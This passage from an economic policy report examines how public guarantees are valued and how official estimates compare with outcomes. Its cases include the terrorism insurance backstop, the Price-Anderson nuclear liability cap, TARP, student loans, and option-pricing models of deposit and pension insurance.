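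In 2026, both chambers of Congress passed bills to extend the program through 2034. The House approved H.R. 7128 by 373 to 15 on June 29, and the Senate passed S. 4395 by unanimous consent on September 28. The bills differ, so Congress must still agree on a single version, as Hemenway (2026) explains in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Neither had become law by October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service.

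The Senate bill would extend the program without other changes. The House bill would extend it, set deadlines for certification, and raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The higher minimum should make almost no difference to the cost, since the government pays nothing until the year's losses reach $200 million. CBO estimates that the House bill would reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion (Congressional Record, 2026). That estimate therefore mostly reflects the existing system of recoupment.

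Congress showed little interest in charging for the cover in advance. The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that one member offered an amendment to cut the federal share to 70 percent, raise the trigger to $250 million and study an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2.

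## The cap on nuclear accident liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owners of US nuclear reactors can owe the public after an accident. For the large reactors that now produce the country's nuclear power, the law promises no federal money above that limit. It leaves Congress to decide who pays the rest, so any federal guarantee of the worst losses is implicit.

### Who pays after an accident

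The amounts below are those in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Damage to the public from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The private insurers of the reactor site |
| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158.0 million per reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge |
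| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

In 1957, insurers could offer only $60 million of cover, so the government explicitly promised the next $500 million, and the law capped liability at $560 million. In 1975, Congress added the shared charge on reactor owners. By late 1982, 80 large reactors had licenses, and insurers and owners could cover the whole $560 million without the government, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

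An explicit guarantee remains for reactors under 100 megawatts, whose owners do not join the pool. These owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for damage above that, up to $560 million.

After an accident, each owner would pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years. At 4 percent interest, the owners' $15.8 billion would be worth about $13.6 billion on the day of the accident. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, adds that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

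Several accidents at once would strain the pool further. If three reactors at one site failed together, as at Fukushima in 2011, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and owners could owe about $74 million a year for each reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller owners and those with several reactors might be unable to pay if the annual charge exceeded $50 million.

### Why the cap is a free guarantee

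Suppose an accident causes $60 billion of damage. Insurers and reactor owners pay the first $16.3 billion. The remaining $43.7 billion falls on taxpayers if Congress covers it and on the victims if it does not. The owners pay nothing more in either case, so the cap works like an option that covers any damage above $16.3 billion, and they pay no premium for it. The cost to taxpayers is harder to define because it depends on what Congress would do. Since 1988, the Price-Anderson Act has set "full and prompt compensation" as the goal, but it does not say where the money would come from.

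Some defenders of the Act have denied that it contains a subsidy, and one of them argues that no accident has ever exceeded the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes replies in *Regulation* (2002) that free cover, like any other guarantee, is valuable even if it never pays out.

A better objection is that bankruptcy already limits what a reactor owner can lose. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, cites the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's later view that without the Act, an owner would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. An owner worth $5 billion with $500 million of insurance could pay at most $5.5 billion of the $60 billion, so the public gets more under the Act. The cap may therefore save an owner little compared with ordinary bankruptcy. It saves much more compared with a law requiring owners to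 insure against all the damage they could cause, which is the comparison most published estimates use.

The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The owner of a single reactor pays only about one ninety-fifth of each dollar of damage its reactor causes between $500 million and the cap, and nothing above the cap. It would still lose the reactor and have to clean up the site. The cleanup after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost about $973 million.

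### From a premium to the cost of a catastrophe

No insurer sells cover for damage above the cap, so its price has to be estimated from other data. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer it from the premium insurers charged to cover the first $160 million of damage and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss.

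Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, give the two conditions. Insurers expect to pay an average of $280,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), and the chance of damage above $10 billion is 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. Many patterns of accidents would satisfy both conditions, so the method also needs a formula for the curve between and beyond them. Dubin and Rothwell chose a log-logistic curve. With q as the damage in millions of dollars:

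Yearly chance of damage above q = 1 / (1 + A × q^b)

The analyst uses the two conditions to solve for the curve's two unknowns, A and b, so that the curve gives the right average payout on the first $160 million and the right chance of damage exceeding $10 billion. The analyst then adds up the damage above the cap, weighted by its probability, to get the expected loss that owners avoid.

Solving the conditions exactly gives A of about 13.6 and b of about 1.24, so among large accidents, one that does ten times the damage is about 17 times less likely. The expected loss per reactor-year is then about $66,000 above a $560 million cap and $36,000 above a $7 billion cap.

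The published figures are far higher. Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the old cap and $22 million after 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that insurers pay only in accidents with total damage below $160 million. Insurers actually pay the first $160 million of damage in any accident. Correcting this error cut the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

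Neither pair of figures follows from the two conditions. With an exact solution, the correction hardly matters, because large accidents are so rare on this curve that they contribute little to insurers' average payout. The fitting procedure may be the cause of the discrepancy. For each condition, it takes the ratio of the fitted value to the target, then looks for a curve that makes the product of the two ratios close to one. That product can equal one even when the premium is ten times too high and the probability ten times too low, although Heyes and Liston-Heyes write that the procedure brings both ratios close to one.

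Even a correct fit would depend mostly on the assumed shape. All three patterns in the table satisfy both conditions.

| Assumed pattern of accidents | Expected loss above $560 million | Expected loss above $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small accidents, plus a rare one costing just over $10 billion | $7,600 | $2,400 |
| Log-logistic curve | $66,000 | $36,000 |
| Nearly every accident costs just under $10 billion | $16.5 million | $5.3 million |

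The highest figure for the old cap is more than 2,000 times the lowest, even though both use the same premium and worst-case probability. The last pattern is unrealistic, but we can rule it out only from knowledge of reactors. The data do not constrain the curve beyond $10 billion, and about half of the $66,000 comes from that part of the curve.

The premium is also weak evidence about expected losses. It includes a charge for the insurers' capital, and insurers refund part of it when claims stay low. An expected loss of $280,000 per reactor-year would imply payouts of more than $650 million between 1996 and 2020 alone. Insurers paid about $522 million, including expenses, on all nuclear liability claims from 1957 to 2018. So far the premiums seem to have overstated the average payout, though one disaster could reverse that.

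Heyes later called both sets of estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed." The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of an accident and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought no one there did, and called this "symmetric ignorance." His own guess was a subsidy of 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a large reactor. He also gave his earlier result as 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but that result was $2.3 million a year, which is only about 0.03 cents.

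Heyes and Liston-Heyes had also applied the method to a reactor in Ontario, where the cap was C$75 million. They tried two probabilities for the worst accident and five levels of damage, and the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor-year. When they assumed the worst accident would cause C$10 billion in damage, making it ten times as likely raised the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. An estimate of the cost of the worst accidents should rise by more than that, which is another reason to doubt the fit.

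### Building the probability from parts

Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace which safety systems would have to fail before radioactive material escaped. They then multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails in one case in 100, and the containment building fails in one case in 10. The chance of a release along this path is then one in a million per reactor per year.

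The probabilities can simply be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If a flood with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 disabled the cooling and containment systems together, a release would be a hundred times as likely as in the pipe example. The choice of a log-logistic curve has a similar weakness, because it comes from models in which an accident grows through a series of independent failures.

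CBO's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) used engineering studies to value the cap. It took accident probabilities and deaths from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. CBO concluded that an accident causing about $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years, and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year.

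A chance of 3 in 100 million multiplied by $500 billion is $15,000, not $600,000, so either the larger figure includes other accidents or one of the inputs is wrong. CBO warned against treating the estimate as precise. It wanted to know whether the cap made nuclear power look much cheaper than it was, and found that even a subsidy ten times as large would add only 1 percent to the cost of power from a new plant.

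Arceneaux and colleagues provide newer data for estimating the subsidy but do not estimate it themselves. In reactor owners' risk assessments, the most extreme accident would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The high figure exceeds today's cap by about $40 billion, though the low figure is below it. If a $57 billion accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening at a reactor each year, the expected loss above the cap would be about $40,000 per reactor-year.

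Arceneaux and colleagues also give a 5 percent chance of core damage over ten years. If this refers to the whole US fleet, the chance is about one in 19,000 per reactor-year. If every case of core damage cost $57 billion, the expected loss above the cap would be about $2.2 million per reactor-year. The estimate therefore depends on how often core damage leads to a large release.

### What three accidents changed

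In 1975, the engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first major US assessment of this kind for the NRC. His team estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers objected that the assessment understated the uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, so the accident gave the method more credibility, though not its exact numbers. It also showed that a core can melt without catastrophe for the public, since the containment held and insurers paid only about $71 million, including legal costs.

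At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled safety systems on a Soviet reactor that had no Western-style containment building. Many Western engineers saw the accident as evidence about the Soviet design rather than their own reactors. But the operators' actions were hard to dismiss, because analysts have little basis for estimating how often operators will deliberately override protections.

The independence assumption failed most clearly at Fukushima, where one earthquake and tsunami knocked out both the main and the backup power, and three reactors melted down. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, about three and a half times the highest cost in the US owners' assessments. Interest in modeling earthquakes, floods and high winds grew after the accident. The NRC required new safety measures, although it still considered a similar accident unlikely in the United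 States.

By 2011, the world's power reactors had accumulated a little over 14,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, that implies about 0.7 expected core melts, and the chance of three or more independent accidents would be under 4 percent. This is evidence that the rate was too low for the world, but Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, not Soviet ones or Japanese plants exposed to tsunamis.

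### A small pool with a long operating record

Bank and mortgage guarantees cover thousands of institutions or millions of borrowers, and failures are common enough to count. The nuclear pool has only 95 reactors, no accident has ever triggered the shared charge, and a single accident could cost more than all earlier claims combined. An accident at one reactor can also hurt the owners of the others in ways that the charge does not reflect. After the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. If US regulators did the same, owners would lose their revenue just as the charges came due.

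Private insurers charged an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 to cover the first layer for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22 percent of the $500 million insured, but it is not the price of the layer that Congress might have to cover.

The operating record of US reactors is better evidence of how often parts fail than of how often the worst accidents happen. US reactors ran for about 2,400 reactor-years between 1996 and 2020 without a core melting. On its own, that shows only that the yearly chance of a meltdown at a reactor is probably below about one in 800. Confirming a chance of one in a million this way would take about three million reactor-years. But because reactor designs changed slowly, engineers could use the operating record to measure how often pumps, valves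 and generators fail, then estimate the chance of a meltdown from those rates. No comparable record exists for frontier AI developers, for whom some have proposed copying the Act.

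## Estimates compared with what guarantees later cost

The Federal Credit Reform Act requires agencies to keep updating their cost estimates for federal loans and loan guarantees as borrowers repay or default. That makes these estimates easier to check than estimates for the worst nuclear accidents, which nobody can check against experience.

### How agencies revise old estimates

All the loans or guarantees that a program makes in one fiscal year form a cohort. Each year, the agency replaces forecast payments with actual ones, updates its assumptions about the remaining years, and recalculates the cohort's lifetime cost. The change is called a re-estimate. If an agency first put a cohort's cost at $5 million and now puts it at $8 million, the budget records $3 million of extra spending this year. OMB publishes a table of re-estimates, and the latest covers loans disbursed between 1995 and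 2025 (OMB 2026).

The CBO paper *Credit Subsidy Reestimates, 1993-1999* (Torregrosa 2000) separates two main sources of error. Interest rates when the loans go out may differ from the forecast, and borrowers may default, repay early or pay fees at different rates than the agency assumed. OMB dictates the interest rate forecast, so only the second kind of error reflects the agency's own judgment.

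If a policy change eases the terms of existing loans, the agency records the cost as a modification, which needs a new appropriation, unlike a re-estimate. But the agency has to estimate that cost when the policy takes effect, often without any data, and later corrections count as re-estimates. In an example from GAO's *Student Loans* (2022), the Department of Education estimated in 2008 that a set of changes, including loan forgiveness for public service workers, would add $4 billion to the cost of existing loans. By May 2022, the government had forgiven $9.5 billion under the forgiveness program and its later extensions, although part of this was for newer loans.

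### The 2008 rescue cost far less than forecast

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) let the Treasury buy or insure up to $700 billion of assets at any one time. In January 2009, CBO expected it to cost about $189 billion. CBO's next estimate was $356 billion, as its *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) explains. The estimate then fell to $158 billion in June 2009, $109 billion in March 2010 and $25 billion that November, according to *CBO Reduces Projected Cost of TARP*, a post by the budget watchdog group CRFB. After the last investment was repaid, CBO (2024) reported a final cost of $31 billion.

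The $356 billion estimate assumed that the Treasury would use the full $700 billion and lose about 51 cents of each dollar. The Treasury disbursed $444 billion and lost 7 cents of each dollar. At a loss of 51 cents per dollar, $444 billion would have cost $226 billion, so lower use explains $130 billion of the $325 billion error and smaller losses per dollar explain $195 billion. This split depends on which change is calculated first. If the loss rate is changed first, lower use explains only $18 billion, because that is what the unused $256 billion would have cost at 7 cents per dollar.

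Use was lower partly because policy changed and partly because economic conditions were better than expected. In July 2010, Congress cut the program's authority to $475 billion, and the Treasury's power to make new commitments expired that October, according to OMB. Elmendorf (2010) noted in *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* that the financial system had stabilized and then improved, so the Treasury needed less money.

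*Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Lerner 2010) breaks the March 2010 estimate down by program, which allows a closer comparison. Negative numbers are gains to the government, and totals may not add up because of rounding.

| Part of the program | March 2010 estimate, $ billion | Final cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer AIG | 36 | 15 |
| Carmakers and related firms | 34 | 12 |
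| Banks | −7 | −24 |
| Investment partnerships | 2 | −3 |
| Help for homeowners | 22 | 31 |
| Uses not yet decided | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 109 | 31 |

The $23 billion for undecided uses is the clearest effect of policy. CBO had assumed that the Treasury would put $45 billion into new programs and lose half of it, but the 2010 law ruled out new programs. The Treasury gave AIG and the carmakers almost as much as Lerner had assumed, but the outcome was $43 billion better because it got more of the money back.

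Dividing the better results between economic surprise and model error is much harder. CBO had discounted the Treasury's expected receipts using market yields on the rescued firms' securities, and those yields rose in early 2009. High yields reflect both a greater chance of default and a higher extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, and both can fall when a crisis eases. The result counts as model error only if a forecaster in March 2009 should have expected the recovery. CBO had warned that the cost could turn out much higher or lower, and it later said the result was near the low end of the range analysts had anticipated.

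Most of the homeowner money was grants that did not have to be repaid. TARP's other $413 billion roughly broke even. CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) points out that help from the Federal Reserve and other federal programs also held down TARP's losses, so the break-even result does not cover the whole rescue.

### Student loans went from a gain to a cost

The Department of Education originally expected the $1.8 trillion of student loans it made from 1997 to 2021 to earn the government $114 billion. By fiscal year 2021, it expected them to cost $197 billion, a change of $311 billion. GAO attributed $122 billion of the change to policy changes and $189 billion to re-estimates, including about $34 billion of interest on the re-estimates.

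Most of the policy cost came from the pandemic, when the government suspended payments and interest. No reasonable forecaster in 2005 would have included that. The re-estimates are more revealing about the forecasts. The largest revisions since 2013 were:

| Revised assumption | Change in estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Borrowers' choice of repayment plan | +$70 billion |
| Incomes and other data for borrowers in income-driven plans | +$68 billion |
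| Chance of default | +$23 billion |
| Time taken to repay | −$36 billion |
| Discount rates | −$63 billion |

In an income-driven plan, borrowers pay a share of their income, and the government forgives any balance left after 20 or 25 years. The department overestimated these borrowers' incomes, which looks mostly like model error. The revisions for plan choice reflect both model error and policy changes, because the government kept adding more generous plans after making the loans. Discount rates are the clearest economic surprise, and they reduced the cost. The recession of 2007–2009 raised it by temporarily drawing many riskier borrowers into the program.

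Small errors in forecasting income growth matter because they compound over decades. In GAO's calculation for a hypothetical group of graduate borrowers, lowering assumed income growth from 5 to 3 percent a year raised the government's cost from $10 to $19 per $100 of loans.

Well before the pandemic, GAO's report on the 2017 budget, *Federal Student Loans*, found that cost estimates for income-driven plans were already more than double the original ones. GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2024) found that the Education Department's model still could not represent borrowers who switch between plans. A replacement that simulates individual borrowers was due for the 2028 budget.

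The $197 billion is itself a forecast, since borrowers have not finished repaying any cohort of loans made since the program began in 1994. The department's auditors declined to give an opinion on its accounts for 2022 and 2023, and in the 2023 audit they found errors in data used for the re-estimates. A July 2025 law changed the rules again, giving new borrowers a different income-driven plan and phasing out most of the old ones by 2028, according to OMB (2026).

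### Re-estimates across programs

Two famous errors are too few to show how large the usual error is. Torregrosa's study, the main attempt to cover all federal credit programs, found that re-estimates between 1993 and 1999 added $8.7 billion to initial costs. Almost two-thirds of that came from one unusual program, which lent money to companies that had won radio spectrum licenses at auction. For all other programs, the increase was $3.0 billion, or about 8 percent of the original subsidy estimates.

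The 8 percent is a net figure, so it understates the size of a typical error. In programs that need annual appropriations, for example, interest rate errors added $1.2 billion to costs and default errors subtracted $1.2 billion.

Torregrosa also looked for bias. If agencies that need appropriations had yielded to the temptation to underestimate, default costs in their programs would tend to rise later, but they fell. In programs that need no appropriation, default costs rose by $2.2 billion (excluding the spectrum loans), mainly because of mortgage guarantees from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Three years later, CBO's *Subsidy Estimates for FHA Mortgage Guarantees* (2003) reported signs that the FHA was overestimating its net collections.

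As Torregrosa acknowledged, the absence of a general bias is weak evidence, because economic growth throughout the period could have hidden estimates that were too low. For losses that come mainly in recessions, seven years of a single expansion are closer to one observation than to seven. The published data were also poor. Fewer than a third of programs appeared to have reported their re-estimates correctly in the budget's most detailed volume, and CBO had to correct the rest with unpublished figures.

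The study covers official estimates that use Treasury rates, and there seems to be no similar study of fair-value estimates. The two large errors can't substitute for one. A fair-value estimate for student loans would have been higher than the official one, and so closer to the later figure, but only because a charge for risk would have offset a mistaken forecast of incomes. For TARP, leaving out the charge for risk would probably have brought the estimate closer to the final cost.

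### Why cash is the wrong test of a fair value

A fair-value estimate should usually be higher than the cash the government ends up paying. GAO showed this with $46 billion of student loans from the 2023 cohort. The loans had an estimated cost of $4.29 billion at Treasury rates and $5.26 billion with CBO's adjustment for market risk. GAO then assumed that every payment would arrive exactly as forecast and recalculated both estimates each year. The Treasury-rate estimate never changed, while the market-risk estimate gradually fell to $4.29 billion.

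The fair-value estimate was 23 percent higher than the eventual cash cost, even though the forecast behind it was perfect. The extra $0.98 billion was the price of the risk that borrowers would pay less in a bad economy, which taxpayers bore whether or not one came.

The earlier example of a promise to pay in a recession, with an expected loss of $2 and a market price of $3, works the same way. A guarantor who sold it every year for a century would expect to collect $300 and pay out $200. The other $100 compensates the guarantor for risk, so it is not a reason to cut the price to $2. For the same reason, the pension insurer's later surplus does not show that CBO's 2005 price was too high, and the Treasury's cash gain on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac does not show that their guarantee was free.

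Actual payments can test a fair-value estimate's forecast of average losses, but testing its charge for risk requires a market price, which is rarely available. Falkenheim notes an exception in the Treasury's rights to buy nearly 80 percent of some rescued companies for a nominal sum, which CBO valued using the companies' share prices. Loan sales, which Torregrosa suggested in 2000, would test the whole estimate at once.

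### What a record without losses can show

Some guarantees have never paid a claim, so there are no losses to compare with the forecast. A clean record still rules out very high probabilities. If the chance of a loss is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

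Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were above this bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 percent chance. For records longer than about 20 years, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of years.

| Years without a loss | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The federal terrorism insurance program has gone about 24 years without a claim. That record alone is consistent with any yearly chance of a claim from zero to almost 12 percent, a range too wide to set a premium from. For a guarantee that would pay $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year if the chance is 0.1 percent and $1.17 billion a year if it is 11.7 percent.

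The record also does little to distinguish between the probabilities that experts are likely to argue about. The probability of 24 clean years is 98 percent if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and 79 percent if it is 1 in 100. Someone who first thought the two chances equally likely should end up only 55 percent sure of the lower one.

Even these bounds are too favorable if the risk is growing, because earlier years are then a weaker guide to the next one. The formula also gives no information about the size of a loss. A guarantee with a 1 percent chance of costing $1 billion and one with a 1 percent chance of costing $1 trillion would have the same record until a loss occurred.

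### A fair test of an estimate for rare losses

Pooling many similar guarantees provides more evidence. An analyst who gives each of 1,000 independent guarantees a 1 percent chance of failing this year expects 10 failures. If the estimate is right, the number will be between 4 and 17 more than 95 percent of the time, so 30 failures in one year would be strong evidence against it.

Pooling works only to the extent that the guarantees fail independently. The same average of 10 failures a year could come from a crisis that happens one year in five and causes 50 failures, with none in other years. Each year is then only one observation of whether a crisis happened, however many guarantees are in the pool. An analyst would need data from several crises, perhaps in different countries, and would have to argue that those countries were similar enough to justify combining their data.

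When there are too few guarantees to pool, the analyst can check forecasts of more common events that lead to the rare loss. With student loans, for example, the analyst can learn without waiting 25 years that borrowers earn less than the model predicted, or that more of them have chosen an income-driven plan. For a bank guarantee, the analyst might check how many banks fall below a certain level of capital. The analyst has to write these forecasts down in advance, with probabilities, and keep the effects of later policy changes separate, because otherwise almost any outcome can be explained afterward.

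Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. A model that gets borrowers' incomes wrong will probably get the cost of loan forgiveness wrong too. But a model can predict ordinary bank losses accurately for decades and still misjudge how many banks would fail together in a crisis, because ordinary years provide little evidence about simultaneous failures.

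## Why valuations of public guarantees go wrong

Most estimates of the seven guarantees depend heavily on one assumption that cannot be checked against the available data. For each guarantee, the table shows the data analysts had and the assumption that affected the estimate most.

| Guarantee | Price or record used | What analysts had to assume | Assumption that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
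| Bank deposits | Bank share prices | Asset values move smoothly; when regulators close a bank | Asset volatility: doubling it raised the premium more than ninefold |
| Pensions | Sponsors' share prices or bond yields | How bankruptcies and shortfalls coincide; future premiums | Asset volatility: a fifth either way moved the ten-year cost from $33 billion to $99 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Bond yields, share prices or past interest rates | Which of these reflects the risk of failure | Chance of failure: 6.4 percent for Fannie Mae from share prices, under 1 in 500,000 from past interest rates |
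| Federal loans | Default records and yields on private loans | Private loans resemble federal ones | Whether to count market risk: a $15 billion saving became a $52 billion cost |
| Banking sector | Prices of stock options | How far bank shares would fall without a rescue | Size of the sector-wide losses that a rescue would prevent |
| Terrorism | Modelers' judgment and reinsurance rates | The odds of an attack; Congress keeps the rules | Recoupment: at 100 percent instead of 140, a $450 million saving became a $900 million cost |
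| Nuclear accidents | Premiums for small losses and engineering studies | The pattern of accidents too large to have a record | Shape of the loss curve: the same data fit costs more than 2,000 times apart |

These estimates are also hard to compare. Marcus points out that analysts have judged some government programs by their worst case and others by their average. The $65 billion that Lucas and McDonald estimated for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is an average. In the same model, Fannie Mae alone had a 1 percent chance of costing at least $252 billion over 20 years.

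### When nobody can trade the underlying asset

Merton's formula assumes that a trader can reproduce the guarantee's payoff by buying and selling the bank's assets. But nobody can trade a bank's whole loan book from minute to minute, so nothing forces the price of deposit insurance to match the formula.

Merton took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, reprinted in *The Derivatives Sourcebook*, and named deposit and pension insurance as cases where it arises. His repair is to find the mix of traded assets whose returns stay closest to those of the untraded asset, then hedge with that mix. The hedge leaves a tracking error. If ρ is the correlation between the mix and the untraded asset, then:

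Volatility of the tracking error = asset volatility × √(1 − ρ²)

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44 percent of the original volatility unhedged, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87 percent. The guarantor has to either hold capital against the remaining risk or sell that risk to other investors, much as insurers buy reinsurance.

By construction, the tracking error is unrelated to the returns on any traded asset. It should add little to the price if the guarantor can spread it over many independent guarantees, but it remains if the guarantor has only a few very large ones. The fix also requires estimates of the untraded asset's current value and past returns, which an analyst has to build from appraisals or accounts.

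When a guarantee cannot be perfectly hedged, several prices can be consistent with the same market data. *Guarantee Valuation in Notional Defined Contribution Pension Systems* deals with public pensions whose returns follow an index that nobody trades. An analyst pricing a minimum return on such a pension has to choose among several methods and cannot tell from market data which is right.

Some evidence suggests that the error from incomplete markets can be small. *Valuing Government Obligations When Markets are Incomplete* (Hasanhodzic and Kotlikoff, 2019) simulates an economy in which people can invest only in risky capital and in bonds that last one period of the model, and cannot share risks with future generations. The standard pricing method still came close to the correct values when it was specified well. The simulated economy is highly simplified, though, and it has a traded risky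 asset exposed to the same shocks as the government's promises, whereas no such asset exists for a guarantee against terrorism.

### A small chance of a large fall

Traders cannot adjust a hedge continuously, but Merton reports that the error is manageable as long as prices move smoothly. A sudden fall is much worse because traders cannot adjust the hedge in time, so they cannot reproduce the option by trading.

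Suppose a firm has $150 of assets for every $100 of guaranteed debt, and its assets have a volatility of 15 percent. For a one-year guarantee, Merton's formula gives d1 = 2.778, d2 = 2.628, and a premium of 0.00429 − 1.5 × 0.00273, or about 2 basis points. The guarantee pays out only if the assets lose more than a third of their value, which is a drop of more than two standard deviations.

If the assets also have a 1 percent chance each year of suddenly halving, the variance rises from 0.0225 to about 0.0250 (0.15² + 0.01 × 0.5²), so volatility rises only to 15.8 percent. An analyst who put that figure into the formula would get a cost of about 3 basis points. But if the assets halve, the firm has about $75 to pay $100, and the government owes about $25. One percent of $25 is 25 cents, or 25 basis points, and ordinary movements add 2 more, so the expected cost is about 27 basis points.

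| Yearly risk to the assets | Volatility | Smooth model's price | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movements only | 15.0% | 2 basis points | 2 basis points |
| Plus a 4% chance of losing a quarter | 15.8% | 3 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Plus a 1% chance of losing half | 15.8% | 3 basis points | 27 basis points |

(If the assets grow slightly faster in other years, so that the jump does not lower their average growth, the last figure is 26.5.)

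The last two firms have the same volatility, but one costs almost three times as much to guarantee, so a better estimate of volatility would not fix the problem. The smooth model would give 27 basis points only if the analyst entered a volatility of about 21 percent, and the analyst would have no reason in the data to do that. In practice the error would probably be larger, because a ten-year record has a 90 percent chance of containing no jump. The analyst would then measure a volatility of 15 percent and report 2 basis points. Even 27 basis points is only the average loss, and the market price is higher if the jump tends to come in a recession.

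Jumps matter much less when they are too small to make the firm insolvent. Lucas and McDonald added a 3 percent yearly chance that Fannie Mae would lose 5 percent of its assets. Its assets exceeded its debts by about 7 percent, so it could have absorbed one such loss, and the 20-year cost rose only from $35.5 billion to $38.3 billion. With a 10 percent loss, the cost rose to $43.8 billion. There is reason to doubt that version of the model, though, because it also implied that Fannie Mae's shares were worth about a third more than their market price.

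The standard fix is to use a model that includes jumps. This requires data on how often jumps happen, how large they are and how averse investors are to them. Put options with low strikes are the best source, because they pay only after a large fall. *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads* estimates the price of downward jumps from put options on a stock index and uses it in a model of companies' debt. This works for crashes that hit the whole market. Pricing a jump confined to one industry requires options on that industry or a long record of similar jumps.

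For banks, risk can also rise quickly without a jump. A loan never repays more than the borrower owes, so its value hardly moves in good times but becomes volatile once borrowers are in trouble. *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default* (Nagel and Purnanandam, 2019) finds that models with constant asset volatility can therefore severely understate the risk of default in good times. Ritchken and colleagues had argued that ignoring the cap on repayment overstates the guarantee's cost. Both can be right, because the direction of the error depends on how borrowers are doing when the analyst measures volatility.

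A more detailed correction is to model the loans themselves. Entrop and Wilkens (2006) do this in *The Valuation of Deposit Insurance in an Arbitrage-free Basel II Consistent Framework* and find that the correlation between a bank's loans and the gap between the maturity of its loans and its deposits can each change the fair premium materially. In some cases, a bank with risky loans was cheaper to insure than one holding default-free bonds. The method needs information on borrowers, which supervisors are more likely to have than outside investors.

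### Prices that already include the guarantee

Market prices can supply the missing information about risk only if investors expect to bear the losses. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent risk-neutral chance of defaulting in a year, and its creditors would then lose 60 percent of their money. They should demand an extra yield of 1.2 percentage points. If they think a rescue is 90 percent likely, they demand only 0.12 points. An analyst who ignored the rescue would divide 0.12 by 60 percent and conclude that the chance of default was 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true figure. The analyst would therefore underestimate the cost of the guarantee, and the error would grow with investors' confidence in a rescue.

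Share prices have the same problem if shareholders expect protection, as Kelly and colleagues argue they did in 2008 and 2009. Lucas and McDonald find that if a guarantee covers only creditors and its value stays a fixed proportion of the firm's assets, the share price still gives roughly the right asset volatility. But the inferred asset value then includes the guarantee, which disappears when the firm fails, so the analyst has to subtract it before estimating what the government would recover. The result may not hold if investors' confidence in the guarantee changes with political news, and Lucas and McDonald could not say whether that would make the shares look too safe or too risky.

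One correction is to compare two prices that a rescue affects differently. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) uses put options on a bank's shares to estimate the chance of default, and credit default swaps to estimate the cost of insuring its debt. Dividing that cost by the chance of default gives the share of their money that creditors expect to lose in a default. For large US banks, this share was about 10 percent before the 2007–2009 crisis, about 40 percent during it and close to 30 percent for much of the 2010s.

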